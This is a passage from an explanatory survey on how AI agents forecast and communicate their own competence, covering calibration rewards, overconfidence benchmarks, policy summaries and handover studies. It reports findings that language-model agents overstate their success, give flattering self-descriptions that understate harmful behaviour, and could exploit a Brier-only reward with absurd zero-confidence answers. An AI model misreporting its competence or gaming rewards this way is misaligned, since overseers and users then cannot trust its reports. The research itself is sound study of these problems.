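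Conformal prediction, another approach, uses the errors in earlier forecasts to set the width of new ones. Israelsen and colleagues describe a version by Guyer and Dietterich that gives a calibrated probability that an agent's total reward will fall within a range the user chooses. The method doesn't require the agent's model to be accurate, but its usual guarantee applies only if new runs resemble those used for calibration. For example, a hospital that calibrated its robot's forecasts during a dry summer would have to collect new runs before relying on them in winter.

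## Can an agent built on a language model say what it is able to do?

The hospital robot cannot answer questions, so the nurse depends on scores and forecasts that other software calculates. Many newer agents can answer questions because they are built on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these agents to solve problems, write code and operate other software. If such an agent planned the hospital's deliveries for the day, the nurse could type a question to it.

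Before the agent starts, a user might ask how likely it is to produce a workable plan, which requires it to forecast its own success. After it finishes, she might ask how confident it is that the plan is right. She might also ask why a delivery robot goes around the stairs, which requires the agent to explain a different agent's policy. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, and a model that does well on one may do badly on another.

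### Why training can encourage confident guessing

Developers commonly train language models on problems with known answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose the best answer a model can find has a 60% chance of being right. Giving that answer earns 0.6 on average, while saying "I don't know" earns 0, so the model learns to guess. The reward is also the same whether the model states 60% confidence or 100%.

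Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this by having the model state its confidence and subtracting a Brier score from the reward:

Reward = o − (q − o)²

As before, o is 1 for success and 0 for failure, while q is the stated confidence. For the answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
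|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

Stating 60% gives the highest average score. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right and the model states probability q, its average score is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q equals p. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. The maximum average score, p², rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

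Some similar rewards lack the second property. If the reward were only the Brier score, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that their combined reward prevents this, but that replacing the Brier score in it with the logarithmic score, another proper rule, does not. In the 60% example, the logarithmic version gives an honest attempt an average reward of about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0.

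They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One set of questions, HotpotQA, requires combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The other set consisted of maths problems. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group:

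| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Maths, combined reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The model trained only for correctness on HotpotQA was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. Its confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. These figures are consistent with nearly full confidence in every answer. Instructing the model to analyse its uncertainty first lowered the calibration error only to 0.34, so the training reward mattered far more than the instructions.

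The combined reward barely reduced accuracy. But on unfamiliar kinds of question, stated confidence was still off by more than 20 percentage points on average, so a hospital could not assume that a model calibrated on published questions would also be calibrated on the hospital's own delivery plans.

### Forecasts for whole tasks

A delivery plan takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied forecasts of success on tasks of similar length. Three models each attempted 100 difficult software repairs. A separate copy of each model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work.

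Other studies used newer models. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked agents for forecasts before they started tasks done by typing commands, such as configuring a server. In a preliminary experiment in *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild programs from documentation and a working copy, then estimate their own scores on hidden tests.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to industrial work. Its 26 engineering tasks include designing an electric aircraft, sizing the structure of concrete buildings and finding vibration features that work on unfamiliar machines. Agents can test their solutions on some cases, but their final scores come from hidden ones.

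| Models | Task | When they forecast | Forecast minus result, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (Kaddour and colleagues) | Software repairs | After | 38 (73% against 35%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (same study) | Software repairs | After | 55 (77% against 22%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (same study) | Software repairs | After | 34 (61% against 27%) |
| GLM-5.2 (Suvarna and colleagues) | Typed commands | Before | 13 to 15 |
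| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model (same study) | Typed commands | Before | 38 to 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko) | Rebuilding programs | After | About 20 |
| Frontier models of autumn 2026 (Cole and colleagues) | Engineering | After | 21 on average |

The agents' engineering forecasts may have been too high because they were based on the cases the agents could test. Agents scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on those, so a forecast based on the testable cases would have been too high by nearly as much as the agents' forecasts were.

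The table cannot be used to rank the models, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks that a leading agent already did well. A model that forecast 70% for every task would look overconfident on tasks selected this way and underconfident on easy ones. Claude Opus 5 averaged 96.8% in the program-rebuilding experiment and usually rated itself more than 10 points too low. Difficulty does not explain every error, though. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 73% of its attempts on the easier set of typed-command tasks and still forecast about 86%.

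The nurse could correct a constant error of 20 points by subtracting it, but the forecasts must also be higher for tasks the agent can do than for those it can't. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5. For forecasts made before the software repairs, the AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts averaged 99%. For forecasts made after the repairs, it was slightly lower for all three. With only 100 tasks, the drop could be chance, but seeing the finished work didn't help much. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair raises the model's forecast.

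GLM-5.2's forecasts of its own success had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better) on the easier typed-command tasks. Always forecasting 73%, its average success rate, would have scored 0.20 or better. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

In the software study, asking each model to look for bugs before estimating its success improved calibration. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by about the same amount for good and bad repairs, and a simple numerical correction could do this better. The other two models' forecasts fell more for bad repairs than for good ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

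### Does experience of failure help?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families nine programming contracts in a row. A model could decline each contract, or accept it and gain $1 for correct code or lose $1 for a failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. The payoffs gave the models a financial reason to learn from earlier contracts, which stayed in view along with their results.

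Every model remained overconfident after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only a little but became much more selective, accepting about half the contracts from the fifth one on, and its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved. Their ability to tell feasible tasks from impossible ones hardly changed. Declining contracts at random would have left the expected profit at zero, so these models must already have had some of this ability and started to use it only after losing money.

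In another experiment, ten models worked through about 500 software tasks and forecast their chance of success again after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with a task. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

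A drop in confidence may not help predict failure either. In the study of software repairs, the forecast chance of success for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts. A supervisor who stopped the work whenever confidence dropped would have stopped many repairs that would have succeeded.

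Developers can also use the experience in training. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied a Brier reward to whole tasks. At every step, Qwen2.5-7B output the probability that it would eventually succeed, and the training software scored each estimate against the final result. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually failed. It completed only about 20% of its tasks, and its average stated confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

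Training raised the AUROC of the agent's first forecast, made before it had seen the result of any action, from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. To find out what had improved, Hathidara had the agent attempt each task several times. It had become better at identifying which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second text game, it also became better at telling good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps. A hospital could use the first ability to decide which jobs to give the agent, but would need the second to notice when a particular attempt is going wrong.

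### Is the answer about this particular model?

Barkan and colleagues found that a model's stated forecasts predict its choices. Models fairly consistently accepted a contract when their forecast was above some threshold, and their decisions were roughly rational, assuming the forecasts were accurate. This evidence of a connection between forecasts and behaviour is weaker than it looks, because the models gave the forecast and then the decision in the same reply. A model may simply have written a decision that matched its forecast.

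A model can also act on a forecast that contains no special knowledge of itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for such knowledge by changing the subject of the question. They asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, and then asked the same about "capable AI agents in general". The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers compared the answers with measured behaviour in nine evaluations, using a correlation in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

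| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

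Asking the model about itself was no better than asking it about AI in general, and produced more flattering answers, with lower estimates of harmful behaviour. Larger models did not describe themselves more accurately than smaller ones.

Most of these evaluations measured conduct rather than competence. The one that measured capability across subjects gave a similar result. After seeing the questions, models gave predictions of their own results that had a correlation of 0.43 with the actual results. Their answers about AI in general had a correlation of 0.40 with those results, and the measured results of other models had one of 0.83. The same subjects are largely hard for different models, so general knowledge about AI helps predict how any one of them will do. But it would not help the nurse discover a weakness peculiar to her hospital's agent, such as a gap in its training data. Before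 relying on an agent's description of itself, a hospital could ask it the same question about AI agents in general and see whether the answer changes.

### Stated confidence or internal scores?

Researchers can compute an agent's confidence from the network's numerical outputs instead of asking the agent, as Sequeira and Gervasio's toolkit does with action probabilities. For language models, a common measure is token entropy, which is low when the model assigns high probability to only a few possible next pieces of text.

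Hathidara compared token entropy with stated confidence on recorded runs from three environments. Before training, token entropy predicted success better in all three. After training, stated confidence was the better predictor. In a simulated online shop, it reached an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.43 for token entropy, which was worse than guessing. Training had made the model more decisive, even on steps that led to failure. The Hopper robot showed the opposite mismatch, since it was competent but its low Confidence scores made it look indecisive.

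A much cruder predictor, which used only the number of steps so far and the length of the output, matched or beat the trained model's stated confidence in two of the three environments. Failed attempts tend to take longer, so a late step is often part of a failure. A forecast based on step count therefore looks good when it is scored over whole runs, but it is no use at the start, when the hospital has to decide whether to hand over the job.

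Damani and colleagues made a similar comparison for finished answers. On HotpotQA, the probability a model assigned to the words of its answer ranked right and wrong answers slightly better (0.72) than stated confidence did after training with the combined reward (0.69), but it was badly calibrated, with an error of 0.36. A probe of the network's internal activity had a calibration error of 0.10 on familiar kinds of questions and 0.38 on unfamiliar kinds, where stated confidence had an error of 0.21.

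Internal scores can be computed at every step without asking the model anything, but they require access to the network, which companies that sell models over the internet often don't provide. Stated confidence works with any model that accepts questions, and a person can read it without knowing the scale. However, an untrained model can produce a precise-looking number that means nothing. Before training, Hathidara's agent stated a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks in one test.

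### Describing another agent's policy

The delivery robot still can't explain its detour, but a language model could do it for the robot. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method that first trains a decision tree to imitate the robot's choices. The method then finds the branch that applies to the current situation, such as "wheels slipping, stairs within three metres, therefore turn left". Finally, a language model turns that branch into plain prose.

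This works for any agent whose situations and actions someone can record, including a deep neural network. However, *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) states that the method works only where a tree can imitate the policy, which excludes dense inputs and so presumably raw camera images. If the tree imitates the robot badly, the language model will write an equally fluent explanation of something the robot doesn't do. The nurse couldn't tell from the text, so designers should report how often the tree's choices match the robot's, especially in rare situations.

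The method also assumes that the rewards are unknown, as *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) states. The tree represents what the robot does in each situation, but not how well it turns out. The nurse could learn from the resulting text that the robot turns left when its wheels slip near the stairs. The language model would also need a record of results to explain whether the robot usually arrives.

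## What should people be shown before they work with an agent?

A written explanation of one detour helps a nurse who has already seen the robot take it, but someone who starts on the ward tomorrow needs a broader picture. Getting that picture by watching the robot work is slow. If a delivery takes five minutes, 1,000 deliveries take more than 83 hours, and the robot spends most of that time rolling down an empty corridor. Researchers have therefore written software that picks a few short clips from an agent's runs to make what they call a policy summary. The rule the software uses to pick the clips will strongly affect what a new nurse comes to believe about the robot.

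### Moments when a mistake would be costly

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed an algorithm of the same name that looks for states where the choice of action matters most. It gives each state an importance score:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of its total future reward if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The score is the difference between the highest and lowest estimates in a state. In an empty corridor, the hospital robot's estimates might range from −8 to −6, for a score of 2. At the top of a wet staircase, they might range from −100 to −10, for a score of 90. Sequeira and Gervasio's toolkit later used the same score for Riskiness.

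The software runs the agent in simulation and keeps a small collection of the highest-scoring states so far. A new state replaces the lowest-scoring one in the collection if its score is higher. The software saves each state as a clip that includes the steps just before and after it for context. It then waits a set number of steps before considering another state, so that the clips don't overlap.

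The most dangerous moments often look alike, so showing them all wastes clips. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the collection and replaces that one only if the new state scores higher. A moderately important state can stay in the collection if nothing else resembles it.

Amir and Amir tested both versions on Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase them. They trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents, each consisting of five 40-step clips with the score hidden, then chose one agent to play for them. Each correct choice earned them ten cents.

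In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips and clips from the start of play. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random ones. The opening clips were especially misleading when participants compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest choice. The best agent apparently took risks early, and participants expected those risks to end its game.

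The second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It beat the basic version only in the hardest comparison, between the agents with 200 and 400 games of training, where it raised the odds of a correct choice about fourfold. Many participants explained that choice by pointing to a clip in which the weaker agent got eaten. Everyone apparently saw the same HIGHLIGHTS clips, so this result may depend on a single event. If the software had picked a game in which the stronger agent got eaten, some participants might have chosen the weaker one.

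### Situations with few acceptable actions

The difference between the best and worst actions can be large because of one terrible option. A car on a motorway could steer into the barrier at any moment, so nearly every state would look important. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, avoid this by comparing the best action with the average one. A state is critical if

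max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold the designers choose. Suppose three of four actions are worth 10 and the fourth is worth −90. The HIGHLIGHTS score is 100, but the best action is only 25 above the average. If one action is worth 10 and the other three are worth −90, the HIGHLIGHTS score is still 100, while the difference from the average rises to 75.

For agents that output only action probabilities, Huang and colleagues define a critical state as one where the entropy of those probabilities is below a threshold, so the agent strongly prefers a few actions. This works only if the agent acts fairly randomly when the choice doesn't matter, so they used soft actor-critic, the algorithm that rewarded the Hopper robot for varying its actions, but they found the version based on values more reliable.

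To choose what to show, the researchers recorded 10,000 steps, kept the most critical 10% and grouped these into ten clusters by the activity in the network's last hidden layer. They showed people the most critical state from each cluster. Someone who knows the task can look for three kinds of error: the agent may take the wrong action, treat a harmless situation as critical, or fail to treat a dangerous one as critical.

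Huang and colleagues first examined how people react to these errors in Pong, where the player moves a paddle to return a ball. They divided 72 participants into six groups. Five saw sets of critical states that the researchers had put together, each with at most one error, and the sixth was told only that the agent won 95% of its games. A wrong action reduced trust (p < 0.0001). A missing critical state or an unnecessary one had no significant effect on trust ratings, and only a weak effect on how often people said they would take control. Even after seeing a correct set, almost half would have taken control in dangerous situations that the agent could handle.

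The main study used two agents that steer a car past slower traffic. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 steps. The other had trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed about once every 640 steps. Their average crash rates were similar, but the second agent failed in a few simple situations that the first had mastered. Sixty participants saw either critical states, random states or one minute of continuous driving from each agent. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

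People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001). In the other two groups, the difference was not significant. This is good evidence that the clips helped people tell the agents apart. But the test combined all seven critical situations, so it doesn't show that people took control in the situations where the worse agent failed, which is what a passenger would need to do.

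### Good moments, bad moments and ordinary ones

Each of these rules selects one kind of moment. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* compared eleven selections, including the agent's best moments, its worst, those where it was certain or uncertain what to do, and those it encountered often or rarely. A "best" moment is a state that the agent values at least as highly as any state that could follow it, and a "worst" moment is one that it values no more highly than any state that could follow.

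Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river by jumping onto logs. The strongest reached level 4.6 on average. A far-sighted agent noticed cars from so far away that it crossed very cautiously. It reached level 2.0 on average, and 70% of its deaths came from running out of time. The third agent had received a penalty of 10,000 for falling into the river, compared with 200 for the others. It never jumped onto a log or got past the first level.

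The researchers recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Each person watched six of the eleven selections, with the three agents side by side. The instructions called the agents "players" so that people would take them for humans. Most selections had four clips of about five seconds each. Participants judged where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

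The next table compares where people thought each agent needed practice with where it actually died. A score of 0 means that the two matched, and 1 means that they were as different as possible:

| Clips shown | Strongest agent | Far-sighted agent | Water-fearing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best moments | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Worst moments | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Certain moments | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
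| Uncertain moments | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Frequent moments | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Rare moments | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Best and worst | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Frequent and rare | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One of each kind | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| One run from a bad moment to a good one | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

Clips of the best moments gave an accurate picture of the strongest agent but misled people about the far-sighted one. Clips of the worst moments did the reverse, and they made all three agents seem to fail about equally. A mixture of clips showing frequent and rare moments gave the most accurate picture overall. Showing one clip of every kind worked poorly, perhaps because the variety confused people. Half of those clips also showed rare or difficult moments, which led people to underestimate the agents.

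The best choice of clips also depended on what people were asked to judge. After watching clips of frequent moments, people ranked the agents almost perfectly by their ability to reach advanced levels (0.00, where lower is better), but gave the least accurate ranking of how much help the agents needed (0.73). With clips of rare moments, the scores were 0.92 for reaching advanced levels and 0.03 for needing help.

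No selection conveyed the limits of the water-fearing agent. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute this to its monotonous behaviour, but their scoring probably contributed. They counted deaths in each region, and this agent never died in the river because it never entered it. A participant who correctly answered that it needed practice on the river would have made the score worse. The count also left out lives lost to the time limit, which is how the far-sighted agent lost most of its lives.

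### How a selection can mislead

HIGHLIGHTS and critical states both depend on the agent's own estimates. Suppose the hospital robot never fell in training, so it never learned that the stairs are dangerous. Its estimates for all actions near the stairs will be about the same, and the software will treat the staircase like any stretch of corridor. The nurse will see clips of lifts and doors but none of the stairs, where the robot is most likely to have an accident. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not identify the states people care about, and suggest combining the importance scores of several agents.

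Huang and colleagues expect a knowledgeable user to notice the missing staircase. Their Pong results make this doubtful, because a missing critical state did not significantly reduce trust even in a game that everybody understood. A hospital would be safer if it listed situations itself, such as wet floors and crowded corridors, and added clips of them regardless of the robot's estimates.

Clips can also raise trust in an agent that doesn't deserve it. In the driving study, people who saw either agent's critical states were less inclined to take control than people who saw random states or continuous driving. This may have been an improvement for the better agent, but the worse agent failed in two of the seven critical situations, so some of the extra trust in it was probably misplaced.

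*I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability can produce similar summaries if they behave alike in the most important states, and it proposes showing people the situations in which the agents disagree. Clips also don't show how often a situation comes up. A nurse who sees the robot get stuck in one clip out of five may conclude that it gets stuck on 20% of deliveries, even if the software searched 1,000 runs to find that moment. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding overall performance figures and a short description of what each clip is meant to show.

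The problem gets worse with several agents, because combining the most likely behaviour of each one may not give the most likely behaviour of the team. Suppose two robots start their rounds in one of three ways. In 40% of runs the first goes to the pharmacy and the second to the laboratory, in 40% they do the opposite, and in 20% both go to the pharmacy. Each robot goes to the pharmacy first in 60% of runs, so a display of each robot's usual route would show both going there, the least common start. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared a summary of coordinated behaviour with side-by-side displays of this kind. In a study with 20 participants, the coordinated summary helped people answer questions about how the agents divided their tasks.

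### Measuring what a person has learned

Researchers can't observe a person's mental model directly, so they give people tasks that require one. The easiest task to score is choosing the better of two agents, as in the Pac-Man experiments. This task is useful practice for a buyer comparing two robots, but a person can choose correctly without knowing where either robot fails. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020) therefore also asked people to describe an agent's strategy. It compared random clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with and without saliency maps, which mark what the agent attends to.

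Deciding whether to send the robot is closer to the nurse's job. Researchers could show her 20 situations, ten of which the robot can handle, and ask whether she would send it in each. They need to count both kinds of error, sending the robot when it would fail and keeping it back when it would succeed, because a nurse who never sends it avoids all ten failures but makes ten deliveries that she could have left to it.

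Predicting what the agent will do next is the most demanding of these tasks. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) had people draw the path they expected a robot to take. She recorded whether the path was optimal and calculated its regret, the difference in total reward between the best path and the one the person drew. On a wet floor, where the hospital robot's expected reward is −10 on the wide path and −16 on the short one, predicting the short path has a regret of 6. Regret is smaller for near misses than for large errors, but it measures whether a person understands the robot's goals more than whether she knows where it will be. If two corridors are equally good, a nurse who predicts the wrong one has a regret of 0 but may still park a bed in the robot's way.

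People's opinions of a summary are easy to collect but a poor guide to what they learned from it. In the second Pac-Man experiment, participants chose the better agent significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary don't know what it left out. In the Frogger study, confidence did not differ significantly between selections overall, although some conveyed the agents' abilities far better than others. In the driving study, people's trust ratings for the two agents did not differ significantly, but their decisions to take control did. Narayan noticed in a pilot that people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. A hospital that chose training clips by how satisfied viewers were would therefore tend to choose clips that don't correct wrong beliefs.

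### Can people learn from the robot's mistakes?

Narayan instead assumed that viewers try to work out the robot's rewards, and chose examples that rule out wrong answers. If a robot taxi drives two extra steps to avoid mud, the penalty for crossing the mud must be at least as large as the penalty for two steps. If it crosses the mud to save four steps, the mud penalty can be no larger than the penalty for four steps. After seeing both examples, the viewer knows the mud penalty is equivalent to between two and four steps and can predict the taxi's route on a new map.

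One study tested whether people learn more if they also have to explain their predictions or correct a wrong one. The 39 participants learned the behaviour of two simulated robots from demonstrations, practice tests and feedback. One group only predicted the robots' paths, a second also explained their predictions, and a third saw a wrong path based on a common misconception and had to explain and correct it. Everyone took a test straight away, and 30 people returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

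The study supported none of its six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in correct predictions, regret, how much they felt they had understood, or how taxing they found the task. On average, the two groups with exercises gave more correct answers on the second test than on the first, while the other group gave fewer, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for correct answers and 0.23 for regret). In addition, five of the 13 people in the explanation group did not return, so the remaining eight may have been the most motivated. The abstract nevertheless suggests that the exercises improved retention.

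Each group had 12 to 14 people, enough to detect only a large benefit, so the exercises may still have a smaller one. Task difficulty mattered much more than the teaching method. On both tests, regret was significantly higher for the robot whose costs were more finely balanced. Predicting mistakes is what people working with an agent most need to get right, but participants never had to do it because both robots behaved optimally.

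Other recent work changes the form of the summary. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes policies in text and uses HIGHLIGHTS clips as the baseline in its user study. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) keeps the clips and adds a breakdown of the rewards behind the agent's decisions.

### When the agent changes

What the nurse has learned about the robot may no longer be true after the vendor retrains it. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how a more accurate system can make a team worse. Suppose an old robot fails on 200 of 1,000 deliveries, all of them on wet floors. The nurse knows this and carries everything herself when the floor is wet, so every delivery arrives. A new version fails on only 100, but 60 of those are on dry floors, where it now misjudges a glass door. If the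 nurse still takes over only when the floor is wet, those 60 deliveries fail. The robot's success rate has risen from 80% to 90%, but the team's has fallen from 100% to 94%.

In an experiment described in Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, people worked with an AI system over many rounds and learned when to rely on it. After round 75, an update changed the system in a way that contradicted what they had learned, and the team's performance fell.

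Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

Compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In the example, the new robot still succeeds on 740 of the 800 deliveries that the old one managed, so the score is 92.5%. On three high-stakes classification tasks, the researchers found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. Their remedy is to penalize new errors during retraining:

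Training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ helps the new version preserve more of the old version's successes but makes it somewhat less accurate. According to Microsoft, developers can often make an update somewhat more compatible without significantly reducing accuracy. Where the loss of accuracy would be too great, they need to explain to users what has changed. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusts the penalty to each user's experience, since a new error matters only to someone who has learned to rely on the system in that kind of case. The results were uneven, and one version improved the trade-off by 72% for one category of user but worsened it by 21% for another.

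These methods were designed for systems that classify single cases. To apply them to a reinforcement learning agent, developers would have to run both versions of the agent from the same starting situations and compare whole runs. Like a success rate, the score would not reflect a change of route. If the new robot reached the same wards as the old one by a different corridor, its compatibility would be 100%.

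Showing people how an agent's new version differs from the old one would cover changes of route as well as new errors. The rule in *I Don't Think So* could be applied to two versions of a robot, so that an experienced nurse would see only the situations where the new version acts differently. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) studies how to demonstrate such changes. Its participants give feedback to an agent that collects coloured balls and avoids lava, then review and judge its updated policies. The researchers trained six versions of the agent with different rewards for the balls, the lava and each step, so an updated policy can have different priorities.

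## What should an agent say during the work, and when should it hand over?

A nurse can learn from clips and training how the robot usually behaves, but she needs messages during the work to know that the floor is wet this morning or that today's delivery will probably fail. Each message takes some of her attention away from patients, and a handover, in which the robot stops and passes the job to her, takes even more.

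### Confidence reports before a task

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested whether people make good use of a robot's forecast. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a map about 30 squares long. Hitting a crater ended the task, and debris threw the robot off course when it drove itself. Participants saw only the area around the robot and the places it had already explored. At any moment they could drive the robot themselves, let it drive itself or abandon the task.

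In some groups of tasks, a sentence above the map stated the robot's confidence in reaching the goal, from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, this sentence came from an outcome assessment based on 100 simulated runs, while for others the software picked it at random. The researchers also gave some participants a competent robot and others one that moved at random half the time instead of following its policy.

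Teams failed significantly less often with genuine reports than with none (p < 0.0001), though a competent driver made more difference than a good report. People also abandoned more tasks when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures may have become abandoned tasks instead of successes. Neither trust rating rose significantly (p = 0.06 for capability and 0.25 for reliability). The lack of a significant rise isn't necessarily a shortcoming, since some of the reports were warnings.

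What people did is more informative than their ratings. The researchers calculated how much of the driving each side did:

Control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / all moves

A team scores 0.6 if the robot makes 24 moves and the person makes 6. Participants left significantly more of the driving to the robot after "good" and "very good" reports than after "bad" and "very bad" ones. They tended to do the same when the reports were random, so a robot with poor self-assessment would have misled them. Even the genuine reports may have overstated the bad driver's ability, because the simulations, as the paper describes them, used the competent policy without the random moves.

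Participants sometimes still let the robot drive after a poor report, and Conlon and colleagues want to investigate whether people are biased towards automation. The payment scheme could also explain this choice. Participants began each task with five points and lost all five if it failed, three if they abandoned it and 0.1 for each manual move. Driving 30 squares by hand therefore lost them three points, so someone choosing between driving the whole way and letting the robot do so should have chosen the robot unless it had more than a 60% chance of failing.

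The related paper *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) also reports an online navigation study. The study found better performance and better-informed choices about when to let the robot drive, and in this analysis trust did increase.

### Asking for help

A robot can also turn its confidence into a request. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, had people work with two image classifiers that were each right 80% of the time. One took its confidence from the probability it gave its chosen label. The other had an extra neural network, trained to predict whether the label was right. When confidence was low, the classifier asked for assistance, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to supply a label. The first eight participants produced these averages for sessions of 50 images:

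| | Confidence from label probability | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels the person let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Correct labels the person replaced anyway | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

A classifier with 80% accuracy gets ten of 50 images wrong, so participants stepped in about 15 times per session with the first classifier and about 12 times with the second. Better self-assessment therefore improved the result while reducing the participants' work. Trust was about 34% higher, and a second round with eight more people gave similar results.

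All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at the laboratory that ran the study. They also looked at every image, so they could catch errors the classifier hadn't flagged. A nurse busy in another room would depend on the requests much more.

The first version of the system asked for help whenever its confidence was below a threshold, initially 50%. The threshold fell by five points each time the person ignored a request and rose by five each time the person stepped in unasked. It therefore adapted to what people were willing to do, which may differ from what the task needs. If a busy nurse ignored four requests in a row, the threshold would drop to 30%, and a robot with 35% confidence would carry on without asking.

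### Warnings that come too late

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) moved the surprise test from simulation to a real wheeled robot. The test deals with changes during a run by triggering a new forecast after an unlikely observation.

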